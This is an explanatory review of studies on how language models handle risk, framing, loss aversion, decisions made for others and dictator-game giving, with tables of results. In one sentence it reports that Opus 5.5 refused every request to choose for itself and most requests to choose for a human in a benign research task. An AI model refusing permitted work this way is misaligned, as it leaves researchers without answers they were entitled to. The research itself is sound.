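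The lists of past payoffs had a clearer effect. All the leading commercial models moved away from maximising expected payoff and became more similar to people. The change was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People moved in the other direction, towards expected payoff, which probably explains part of the increased similarity for the reasoning models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed sharply. A model may therefore choose differently when given a record of past returns than when told the odds.

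### The same outcomes in different words

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested framing in the stricter sense. They wrote four scenarios, including an outbreak and a wildfire, in which 600 units of something were at risk. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version with the same facts. The models answered with a single letter and without reasoning first. The first two columns below give the share of runs that chose the safe option:

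| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models reacted in the usual human direction, but it is unclear whether they reacted more strongly than people. In a comparison group of 198 students, the gap between gain and loss framings was 19 points for decisions made with little or no extra information. The students always saw the outbreak and a reserve fund framed as gains, and then a storm and the wildfire framed as losses, so the topic and the order could also have affected their answers. For this reason, Chandramouli and Gernand do not directly compare the size of the gap in students and models.

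The last column gives the results when models could first read up to four cards with details such as costs and side effects. The gap narrowed for every model except GPT-4o mini. However, most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option under both wordings without making them less sensitive to the wording.

Small changes in wording also mattered. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss description, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A single version of the outbreak problem is therefore a poor measure of how susceptible a model is to framing.

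None of the six models reasoned before answering. Framing could still affect the choices of reasoning models in the outbreak problem, even if they maximise expected payoff, because both options save 200 people on average and so expected value gives no reason to prefer either one.

Framing can also affect a model without changing its choices much. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which chose the certain option in all 500 runs when the options were worded as gains and in 485 of 500 when they were worded as losses. But the probabilities Jev gave for the two options changed substantially with the wording.

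Framing affects advice as well as choices. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed in 32% of 6,644 matched sets. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, but a user who gets a clear "no" instead of an uncertain answer may still act differently.

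### Loss aversion in choices and ratings

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, published in October 2026, used gambles that mix gains with losses. Nine models chose between a certain amount and a gamble with equal chances of two outcomes, with amounts up to £12. The fitted values of the loss-aversion parameter *λ* ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, against human estimates of 2.25 and 1.96. If value is linear, a model in that range would need a possible gain of $88 to $159 to accept an equal chance of losing $100.

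Although the models showed weak loss aversion, most took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of trials when it had the same expected value as the certain amount. A model can therefore prefer certainty without giving losses much extra weight.

The models also rated how each gain or loss would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. When they rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of £6 to £12 at about −26. People who did a similar task gave gains and losses about equally strong ratings.

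This asymmetry largely disappeared in the models' choices. This may be because a choice always involves comparing outcomes, whereas the models had rated each outcome on its own. That explanation is simpler than supposing that models have separate ways of rating and choosing. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the asymmetry vanished for GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed for Kimi K2.5, and the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. A model's rating of a single loss is therefore a poor guide to its choices.

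The models' emphasis on gains may come partly from their pretraining text. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, also rated gains more strongly than losses, so post-training cannot be the only cause. This evidence comes from one base model and an earlier version of the prompts.

Newer models also appear to be less loss-averse than older ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, compared four OpenAI models with 747 people on 90 gambles. GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss-averse as people, and GPT-4.1 gave losses slightly less weight than gains. Models and people were both told to maximise their points, so some of the trend could come from newer models following that instruction more closely.

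GPT-4.1's results show why loss aversion and framing need separate tests. The model was not loss-averse in this study, yet its choices shifted by 62 points when the wording of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios changed. Prospect theory allows this combination because the curvature of the value function can produce a framing effect even without loss aversion (*λ* = 1).

Reasoning may weaken loss aversion further. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3 4B showed little loss aversion when it reasoned before answering, and it weighted outcomes almost in proportion to their stated probabilities. Tak and colleagues did not estimate these preferences for models that answered without reasoning, because those models' choices often broke basic rules of consistency.

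### Imitation of human choices

A model trained on human writing might be loss-averse because it copies what people are reported to do. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B whether they would accept coin tosses with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of $2 to $7. Before the models chose, the prompt gave an invented report of what most people had done. In some runs, it said that most people had rejected the toss with a $5 loss. In others, it said that most had accepted even a $6 loss.

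Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated *λ* from the loss at which a model stopped accepting. If a model accepts a $4 loss but rejects a $5 loss, its *λ* lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and they used the midpoint of 1.35. In another experiment, the models read the abstract of a real paper about loss aversion instead of the invented result.

| What the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Most people were loss-averse | 1.22–1.26 | 1.74 |
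| Most people favoured gains | 1.07 | 0.93–0.94 |
| A paper reporting a human *λ* of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| A paper reporting a human *λ* of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Both models became more loss-averse after reading about loss-averse people. The effect was almost the same whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43, although the smaller sample is much weaker evidence about people in general. The results with real papers are less informative because the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so a model that adopted the paper's findings may simply have been following that instruction.

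The imitation could also be illogical. In another experiment, the models learned that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Because the currencies were worth the same, this choice shows only that people prefer more money to less. But GPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred Tenits, and both models tended to favour the currency that people had chosen.

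These experiments show that describing human behaviour in the prompt can produce a human-like bias, but they do not show that training on human text does the same. Without a paper to read, GPT-4o had a *λ* of 1.09, and Qwen2.5 72B gave gains slightly more weight than losses. If the models reproduced the best-known human estimates, both values of *λ* should have been around 2.

The human estimates are in dispute. The three papers in the experiment were meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and their estimates of the average human *λ* were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The lowest figure comes from a meta-analysis that Yechiam co-authored, which covers only gambles with gains and losses of similar size. If that figure is right, many models are about as loss-averse as people, so the claim that models are less loss-averse depends on the higher estimates.

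### Whether newer models are more human-like

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers about preferences. This seems to conflict with the decline in loss aversion and the drift towards risk neutrality in newer models.

They gave 12 models from 2022 to 2024 a set of classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Six of the questions concerned preferences. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, and its successor Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, newer models were more often correct. The table gives the share of human-like answers to the preference questions from the most advanced model in each family:

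| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as a gain or a loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging gambles one by one | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Preferring known odds to unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Less patience about immediate rewards | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

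Much of the apparent conflict comes from adding the results for these questions into one total. Only two of the four models gave mostly human-like answers about loss aversion, and none did so about probability weighting. Two of the other questions concern unknown odds and waiting for rewards, which a measure of loss aversion does not cover. A model's total can therefore become more human-like while its loss aversion falls.

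Studies also disagree partly because they tested models of different ages and kinds. Bini and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and their newest models date from 2024. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared OpenAI models and found that loss aversion fell to the human level in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then below it in GPT-4.1. A study that stopped at GPT-4o would have found only that models were becoming more human-like.

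GPT-4 was about as loss-averse as people in one study but never gave the human-like answer in the other. The task is a more likely cause than differences between models, since both studies tested GPT-4. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimated *λ* from many gambles, whereas Bini and colleagues used a single question, which can only show whether *λ* is above or below a certain value. For example, if someone who values money linearly refuses a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, their *λ* is above 1.1, but it could be 1.2 or 2.5.

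The wording of the prompts may also affect the results. Bini and colleagues kept close to the original questions, which appear in many textbooks, so a model may have already learned the typical human answers. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in their questions to reduce this risk. In one test, Bini and colleagues added a summary of prospect theory to the prompt and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that describing a bias can encourage it.

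Models may also choose more like people do when the options have the same expected value. The first question in the table has two versions. One gives the model $1,000 and then offers either a certain gain of $500 or a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. The other gives it $2,000 and then offers either a certain loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the model would end up with $1,500 if it took the certain option, and with an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000 if it gambled. Three of the four models still took the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most people do.

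Unknown odds also leave expected value undetermined, and all four models avoided them in every run. Qwen3 4B almost always avoided them too, even when it reasoned first and showed little loss aversion. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's currency experiments, models imitated people less when doing so lowered the expected value. When people had a real preference for one currency, models followed it in 37.5% of runs if this did not reduce the expected value, and in 17% if it halved it.

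Probability weighting is an exception. The original questions compare a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning or losing $5,000 with a certain gain or loss of $5, so the expected values are again equal. Most people take the gamble when they could win $5,000 but accept the $5 loss when they could lose $5,000. None of the four models followed that pattern in any run.

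## Risky choices made for other people

In the outbreak problem, unlike most of the gambles so far, the chooser decides how much risk to take with other people's lives and has no personal stake in the outcome. Researchers can still use the choice to measure risk aversion because its options have probabilities and expected values. But a preference for the safer option may also reflect a moral view about what the chooser owes those people.

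### Why caution can be a moral choice

Suppose a rescue team can reach only one of two collapsed buildings. It has a 60% chance of saving all 40 people in the first, or a 40% chance of saving all 60 people in the second. Either way, it saves 24 people on average. Unlike pulling the lever in the trolley problem, neither option harms anyone to save others.

A team that goes to the first building may be acting out of duty. Unlike someone who gambles with their own money, the people in the buildings haven't agreed to the risk, so the team may want the option it could best defend to them if the rescue failed.

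The team may instead value each additional life less, as risk-averse people do with money, so that the sixtieth person saved counts for less than the first. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) says that people value lives this way and considers the result incoherent.

A third possibility is a threshold, an outcome so bad that avoiding it comes first. If the team most wants to avoid saving nobody, it should choose the first building, where the chance of that is 40%, compared with 60% at the second. There is also a moral case for the second building, since going there gives more people a chance of survival.

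Choosing the first building doesn't show which of these reasons led to the choice. Risk and morality may overlap in more than the wording of vignettes. According to the Harvard Gazette (2010), Shenhav and Greene found that at least some moral decisions rely on the same general brain mechanisms as choices about goods such as money and food. This makes it reasonable to study moral choices with the tools of risk research, but someone who is cautious with money may not be cautious with lives.

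### Gambles with lives

In *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a similar rescue decision. Each model played the commander at an earthquake, a wildfire or a chemical spill. The safer option had a 60% chance of saving 40 people, and the riskier one had a 40% chance of saving *N* people. The expected values are equal when *N* is 60, so a risk-neutral model should switch to the riskier option at about that point. A risk-averse model should switch only at a larger *N*.

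To find the switching point, Cohen and colleagues started with *N* at 60 and ran the vignette 50 times. If the model favoured the safer option on average, they doubled *N*, and if it favoured the riskier one, they halved it. Once they had one value on each side of the switch, they repeatedly tested the midpoint until the two values were no more than five people apart. For example, a search that ends at 74 tests 60, 120, 90, 75, 68 and 72. The model prefers the safer option at 60, 68 and 72 and the riskier one at 75, 90 and 120, so it switches between 72 and 75. A model that always follows expected value ends at 58, 60 or 62, depending on which option it prefers when their expected values are equal.

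Six of the eight models had a median switching point between 58 and 62, whether or not the prompt stated the expected values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched at 74 when the prompt left them out and at 66 when it included them. With 74 people at risk, the riskier option saves 29.6 on average, so the model was giving up as many as 5.6 expected lives for a better chance of success. Stating the expected values reduced this to 2.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched at 80 without the expected values and at 62 with them, but the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 62 to 80, so the wording may have made no difference.

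A switching point near 60 does not mean that a model always chose the option with the higher expected value. The table gives the four models that chose the lower one more than once. The last two columns cover only the values of *N* that Cohen and colleagues tested both with and without stated expected values:

| Model | Switching point, unstated | Switching point, stated | Lower-value choices, unstated | Lower-value choices, stated |
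|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 66 | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 62 | 15.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 58 | 58 | 27.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 58 | 12.5% | 0.0% |

All four models followed expected value more closely when the prompt stated the expected values, even though it always contained the numbers needed to calculate them. Stating the values may have supplied the result of a calculation the models were not doing, or it may have implied that expected value was what mattered. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

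### Close splits between the options

To reduce refusals, Cohen and colleagues asked the models to divide seven priority points between the two options rather than choose one. Seven points cannot be divided equally, so every answer favours one option. In 58.8% of answers the split was 4–3, the narrowest possible. For Haiku 4.5, that share reached 99.3% when the expected values were not stated.

A single 4–3 answer may express a slight preference, or the model may treat the options as equal and have to give the odd point to one of them. Repeated runs help distinguish these cases. Cohen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 without stating expected values, at six steps between 60 and its switching points. At five of them, it favoured the safer option in 40 to 50 of the 50 runs, which is a weak but systematic preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's runs were mostly split between the two options, so its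 27.7% reflects disagreement among runs more than a preference for risk.

Even a consistent 4–3 split could have more than one cause. The model may follow a rule such as giving the odd point to the safer option whenever the two are close, which Cohen and colleagues would still count as a risk preference. A habit of favouring the first option could produce the same split, because the earthquake vignette described the safer option first. Sonnet 4.6 had a similar habit in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, but this can't fully explain its caution here, because that caution weakened when the prompt stated the expected values.

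The importance of a 4–3 split depends on how the user acts on it. A commander who sends the whole team to the option with more points would respond to 4–3 and 7–0 in the same way, but one who divides the rescuers in proportion to the points would split them almost evenly between the two sites after a 4–3 answer.

### What people do when lives are at stake

Cohen and colleagues had no human sample. The human study closest in design is Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, which asked people to choose between a lower chance of rescuing more people and a higher chance of rescuing fewer. Yeo found that preferences differed widely, with some people risk-seeking and others risk-neutral. In *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, people leaned towards the riskier option in fires, air crashes and marine accidents.

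Human baselines for the outbreak problem vary widely, even among versions that describe the outcomes as lives saved. In *Reference-Point Theory*, 82% of participants were risk-averse. Shimizu and Udagawa (2018) found in *Is human life worth peanuts?* that 72% of a Japanese sample preferred to save 200 of 600 people for certain. But in *Education and Decision-Making*, only 42% of a Chinese sample chose the certain option when 6,000 lives were at stake.

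Willingness to gamble also depends on who is in danger. Shimizu and Udagawa's participants took the gamble 28% of the time for 600 strangers, 37% for six strangers and 42% for a family of six. The gamble always had a one-third chance of success. Diminishing value could explain why participants were more cautious with 600 people than with six, but not any extra willingness to gamble for a family over six strangers, because the number of lives is the same.

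A single number from these results is weak evidence that a model is human-like. If lives had the same kind of utility function as money in the price-list studies, Sonnet 4.6's switching point of 74 would imply a risk-aversion coefficient of about 0.34, which is within Holt and Laury's range of 0.3 to 0.5 for small sums. But people may be less cautious in rescue scenarios than with money, and the model could also have switched at 74 because it gave too little weight to the 40% chance. Cohen and colleagues used only one pair of probabilities, so they cannot separate this effect from that of the utility function.

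Chandramouli and Gernand gave the outbreak problem to both models and students, but under different conditions. When the options were worded as gains, their models took the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs, compared with 42% to 82% of people in the three samples above. This suggests that the models favored certainty unusually strongly, although the scenarios and samples differed. Cohen and colleagues' vignettes offered no certain rescue, which may partly explain why most of their models looked risk-neutral.

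### Gambling with another person's tokens

On average, people take about as much risk for others as for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found an average difference of 0.009 standard deviations. The difference varied with the kind of decision. People took 0.27 standard deviations less risk for others in medical choices and 0.55 more in choices about relationships. In choices about money, the difference was 0.01.

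Individuals are not very consistent across tasks when they take risks for other people. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, about a third of subjects took more risk with another person's money than with their own, and about a third took less. Only 3% deviated in the same direction in all three tasks.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models distinguish between beneficiaries. They had each model face the 20-token gamble for itself, for a human and for another AI. The table gives certainty equivalents in tokens, and a risk-neutral model would score 9.50:

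| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, although Llama only moved from slightly risk-seeking to roughly neutral. GPT-5.6 and the other three models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B) made no meaningful distinction between the two.

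The models' greater caution for humans may reflect a prediction about people's preferences rather than necessarily a sense of duty. The prompt asked the model to estimate what the person would prefer, and a model that has learned that most people are risk-averse should choose cautiously for them. If the models were making such a prediction, they were probably still not cautious enough. Even Kimi K3's figure of 7.76 tokens is above the 5.0 to 7.4 that Holt and Laury's range implies for people. GPT-5.6 either treated the person as risk-neutral or ignored the instruction to consider their preferences.

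This also limits the comparison with people. Batteux and colleagues included only studies in which participants chose for someone else, and excluded those in which they predicted what another person would choose. A closer test would ask models to choose for the user without mentioning the user's preferences.

Whether people are more cautious for others also depends on the options. *Self-other differences in decision making under risk* (2018) found that people were more cautious for others when choosing between possible gains, but not when both options were risky. Mikaelson and colleagues always offered a sure amount, while Cohen and colleagues offered two risky options. A model that behaved exactly like a person might therefore be more cautious for others in the first study but not in the second.

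Not all human studies find that people are more cautious when choosing for others. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, risk-averse people took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, and risk-seeking people took less. Opus 5 was mildly risk-averse when choosing for itself but, unlike the risk-averse people in that study, became more risk-averse when choosing for a human.

Opus 5 became about as cautious with its own tokens as with a human's when its tokens determined how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. Its certainty equivalent for itself fell by 1.06 tokens to about 8.0. Telling it that each of the human's tokens was worth $10 did not reliably change its choices. The same information made Gemini 3.8 Flash more cautious by 0.67 tokens. None of these changes affected GPT-5.6's choices.

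Opus 5.5 again refused too often to allow a comparison. It declined every request to choose for itself and 69% of requests to choose for a human.

### The pension fund and other realistic scenarios

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote thirteen scenarios with realistic details. Six were about human affairs, such as drought-resistant crops, a subway extension and a pension fund. The other seven were about an AI's own situation, including its computing power and how many decisions it could make without human review. Each scenario offered a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

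Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the pension fund scenario, where the model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers. The model chooses between a fund with a fixed annual return for ten years and one that returns either 12% or 2% a year, for an average of 7%. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the fixed return. In sample answers, Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a guaranteed 5.5%.

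The average return understates what these choices give up, because returns compound. At 5.5% a year, $100 grows to $171 in ten years. The riskier fund turns it into either $311 or $122, and the average of $216 is what a guaranteed 8% a year would produce.

Opus 5's explanations combined all the reasons for caution described earlier: its duty to teachers who had not consented to the gamble, the view that a surplus would help them less than a shortfall would hurt them, and the possibility that a 2% return would leave the fund unable to pay their pensions. Because these reasons appeared together, it is unclear from the answers which one mattered most.

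Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not be the actual cause of its choice, and two of Opus 5's answers illustrate the problem. Offered a certain 5%, it took the safe fund in one run and justified this with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5. In another run it took the gamble, on the grounds that the riskier fund would be worth 5.9% a year even with a coefficient of 10. That figure is right for a single year's growth, but over the full decade the same coefficient gives only about 2.8%, so the arithmetic did not support the choice.

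A threshold can also make the gamble the better choice. In one answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash pointed out that pension funds usually count on returns of 6.5% to 7.5%, so a certain 5% would guarantee a shortfall. If the fund needs 7%, the safe option always misses the target, while the gamble meets it half the time. Caution about missing a target is therefore different from a general preference for certainty.

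Mikaelson and colleagues tested thresholds more directly with scenarios in which a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models were often risk-averse in these scenarios, and changing the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the range between the worst and best outcomes, compared with 15% to 24% in similar scenarios without a stated consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a stated threshold gives the model a clear rule to follow, whereas without one it has to decide each time whether caution is appropriate.

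Concern for other people cannot explain all of Opus 5's caution. Compared with its choices on gambles presented without a scenario, its choices shifted most in the scenario about its own autonomy. In one run, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on being allowed either 80 or 10. It chose the certain 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and explained that human oversight catches its errors. This looks more like a view about how much freedom an AI should have than an attitude to risk.

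In the realistic scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash seem to reverse a human pattern. Batteux and colleagues' analysis found that people were more cautious for others than for themselves in medical decisions but not in financial ones. The two models were cautious about the pension fund but close to neutral when choosing a treatment for a disease.

The difference may come from the scenarios. Nearly all the financial studies in Batteux and colleagues' analysis used small sums, so they are weak evidence of how people would manage a pension fund. In the medical scenario, the riskier treatment gave half of the patients 15 more years and the other half 2. The average across many patients is predictable, so the policymaker is deciding how unequal the results should be more than how much risk to take. If people faced the same scenarios, they might respond as the models did, neutral about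 risk in the medical one and cautious with the pension fund.

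## Self-interest against the good of others

Psychologists and economists call a choice prosocial when it benefits others. Some of these choices take nothing from the chooser, as when a commander sends rescuers to one building instead of another, but many leave the chooser with less. Most tests of prosocial behavior require a sacrifice, because helping without one is weak evidence that the chooser cares about anyone.

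### Altruism, fairness and cooperation

Altruism means giving something up to benefit someone else. Fairness means following a standard for dividing things, such as equal shares. Cooperation means doing one's part in something that leaves everyone better off if enough people join in.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have $10 and can put any of it into a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and they split it equally. Anna knows that Ben will put in nothing. If she puts in all her money, the pot grows to $15, so she ends up with $7.50 and Ben with $17.50. This is altruistic, because she loses $2.50 and he gains $7.50. But if fairness means equal shares, it isn't fair, since keeping her money would have left them both with $10.

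Anna could also cooperate without being altruistic. If she and Ben were playing many rounds, she might contribute only to persuade him to contribute too, because each would get $15 a round if both contributed everything.

### Giving in the dictator game

The recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse the money or retaliate, so a dictator who cares only about money gives nothing. Human dictators give about 28% of the money on average, according to a 2011 survey of experiments by Christoph Engel.

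Most models give more than people do. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 46.4% when the prompt included no persona. The researchers calculated this average from the probabilities the model assigned to different amounts in response to one prompt, so it doesn't show how much the model's giving depends on the wording.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested the effect of wording directly. They gave eight models ten versions of the instructions and ran each version ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit (various currencies, litres of water or kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

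Most models typically split the money evenly under all these conditions. When they did not, they usually gave more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Qwen2.5 7B favoured itself more often than the other models.

Some models also reacted to details that should not matter. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people give a smaller share. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but the long one from DeepSeek's chatbot made several more generous. The same model may therefore give different amounts in different products. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku varied much less and rarely gave much more or less than half.

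Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B gave more than people did, but that Llama 3.1 8B did not differ significantly from people. The same Llama model gave 46.4% in the other study. With 100 runs, a gap as large as the one between 46.4% and Engel's human average of 28% would have been significant. So either Llama gave less under Wang and colleagues' prompt, or their human players gave more than Engel's average. Those players came from Mei and colleagues' data, which cover mostly college and high school students.

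Mei and colleagues had already found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave exactly half in every session. Many of the students gave nothing, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 ever did. An average doesn't show this difference. If 40% of people gave nothing and the rest gave 47%, as Llama did, the human average would be 28%. Models may exceed the human average largely because they rarely keep everything.

None of these studies tested a dictator newer than the models of spring 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

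### Generosity or a rule about equal shares

Mei and colleagues looked for a formula that could explain the choices of models and people across several games. In the simplest version, a player values an outcome as

$$U = b \times \text{own payoff} + (1-b) \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

A *b* of 1 describes a completely selfish player, and a *b* of 0 describes one who cares only about the partner. The best-fitting value was 0.5 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.6 for people, which suggests that the models gave their partner's payoff slightly more weight than people did.

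This formula can't explain why GPT-4 always gave exactly half as dictator. With a *b* of 0.5, every way of dividing $100 has the same value, including keeping it all. Mei and colleagues also tried a version in which each extra dollar matters less to the person who gets it:

$$U = \left(b\sqrt{\text{own payoff}} + (1-b)\sqrt{\text{partner's payoff}}\right)^2$$

Now a *b* of 0.5 makes an even split the best choice, and someone who gives $28 has a *b* of about 0.62. But a player who follows the rule "divide things equally" would also give half, whatever weight they put on the other person's payoff.

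Rules may explain human giving as well. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), dictators give because they feel psychological discomfort when they break the norm of an equal split. The discomfort grows as the split becomes less equal, and it is greater in people who tend to follow rules. Tak and colleagues add that people may give to protect their self-image. A gift in the dictator game is therefore not a pure measure of altruism, even for people.

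There is some evidence that Llama 3.1 8B follows an equal-split rule. It originally gave 46.4%. A selfish persona cut this by more than half, but a generous one raised it by less than 3 percentage points, to just under half. If the original figure reflected moderate generosity, the generous persona should have raised it well past half. The small increase fits an equal-split rule better, although the model may also have learned that generous people give half.

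The same model was much less generous in the trust game, where an investor sends money to another player, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. Llama invested only 16.4% of its money. People send about half, according to the human figures in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). A player who gives away nearly half of its money in the dictator game should be willing to send at least as much when the recipient gets three times the amount. Llama's choices in the dictator game are therefore a poor guide to how it treats others in general.

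GPT-4o's choices in the ultimatum game raise a similar doubt. This game works like the dictator game, except that neither player gets anything if the recipient rejects the offer. GPT-4o gave $50 of $100 in every run as dictator, but it did not require an equal share as the recipient in the ultimatum game. It was willing to accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs, while people generally demanded more.

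These choices could reflect selflessness, or GPT-4o may have given a familiar answer to each question. An even split is the common idea of fairness, and accepting any positive offer is the textbook solution to the ultimatum game. Teo argues that models reproduce the rational solutions of well-known games because those solutions appear in their training text. That would explain why GPT-4o accepts $1, but not why it gives $50, since the textbook solution to the dictator game is to give nothing.

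Changing the value of the gift would help separate these motives. The table shows what a dictator with $100 should give under three different rules:

| Value to the recipient of each $1 given | To make payoffs equal | To make the total as large as possible | To give half the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $80 | $0 | $50 |
| $1 | $50 | any amount | $50 |
| $4 | $20 | $100 | $50 |

In the ordinary game, where the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given, a concern for equal outcomes and a habit of answering "half" lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices only in the other two versions.

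Wang and colleagues had four models divide 100 points between themselves and another player at exchange rates that changed over 25 rounds. The models averaged 0.968 to 0.999 out of 1 on the consistency score also used for risky choices, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 in similar human experiments. But a high score could reflect a simple habit. A model that gave away half of its points every time would also score 1, because someone with stable preferences could make the same choices.

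### Real and imaginary money

A person who gives away $28 in a paid experiment goes home with $28 less, but a model loses nothing, so its gift may not count as altruism. A model that had no use for money and cared about the recipient should give everything away. Some models come close to this in Einwiller and colleagues' tests, but the usual choice is an even split, which fits better with a rule about sharing.

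People may also give more when the money is hypothetical. If so, the fairest baseline for a model would be people answering a hypothetical question. For example, if people gave 40% of hypothetical money instead of 28%, the gap between them and Llama 3.1 8B would shrink from about 18 percentage points to 6. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence on whether people behave differently with real and hypothetical payments as inconclusive, so the size of this correction is uncertain.

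People might exaggerate their kindness to make a good impression, and models can also respond to an apparent audience. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 gave significantly more as dictator when the prompt asked it to explain its choice or mentioned that the host of the game was watching. Researchers often ask models to explain their choices, which could raise the generosity they measure.

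A model acting for a user can also make choices with the user's real money. If it gives half of the user's budget to a stranger, it is generous, but the user bears the loss. To predict how a model would behave in this role, researchers would need to test it with a budget it manages for another person, since it might treat that money differently from money the prompt describes as its own.

### Collective action vignettes

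Many everyday conflicts between self-interest and the common good do not involve dividing money. In a drought, for example, each household would rather use as much water as it likes, but everyone suffers if all of them do. Researchers can describe such a collective action problem in a vignette and ask what the person in it should do.

In the first study of their 2025 paper, Cheung and colleagues used nine of these vignettes to compare the answers of 285 people from a representative US sample with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people in these collective action problems. Dolan's examples of the choices they favoured are donating money and helping a competitor. The study also included 13 moral dilemmas, in which the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

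The people in this study also answered hypothetical questions, so imaginary stakes alone cannot explain why the models were more altruistic. If people exaggerate their kindness in such answers, the models exceeded a human baseline that was already too high.

However, the models' altruism depended heavily on whether it required action. 404 Media describes one vignette as "You have a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people", and the choice is to quit or stay. Staying is altruistic, but it also means changing nothing. The models almost always chose the altruistic option in cases like this, but when it required action they chose it only about half the time, as people did.

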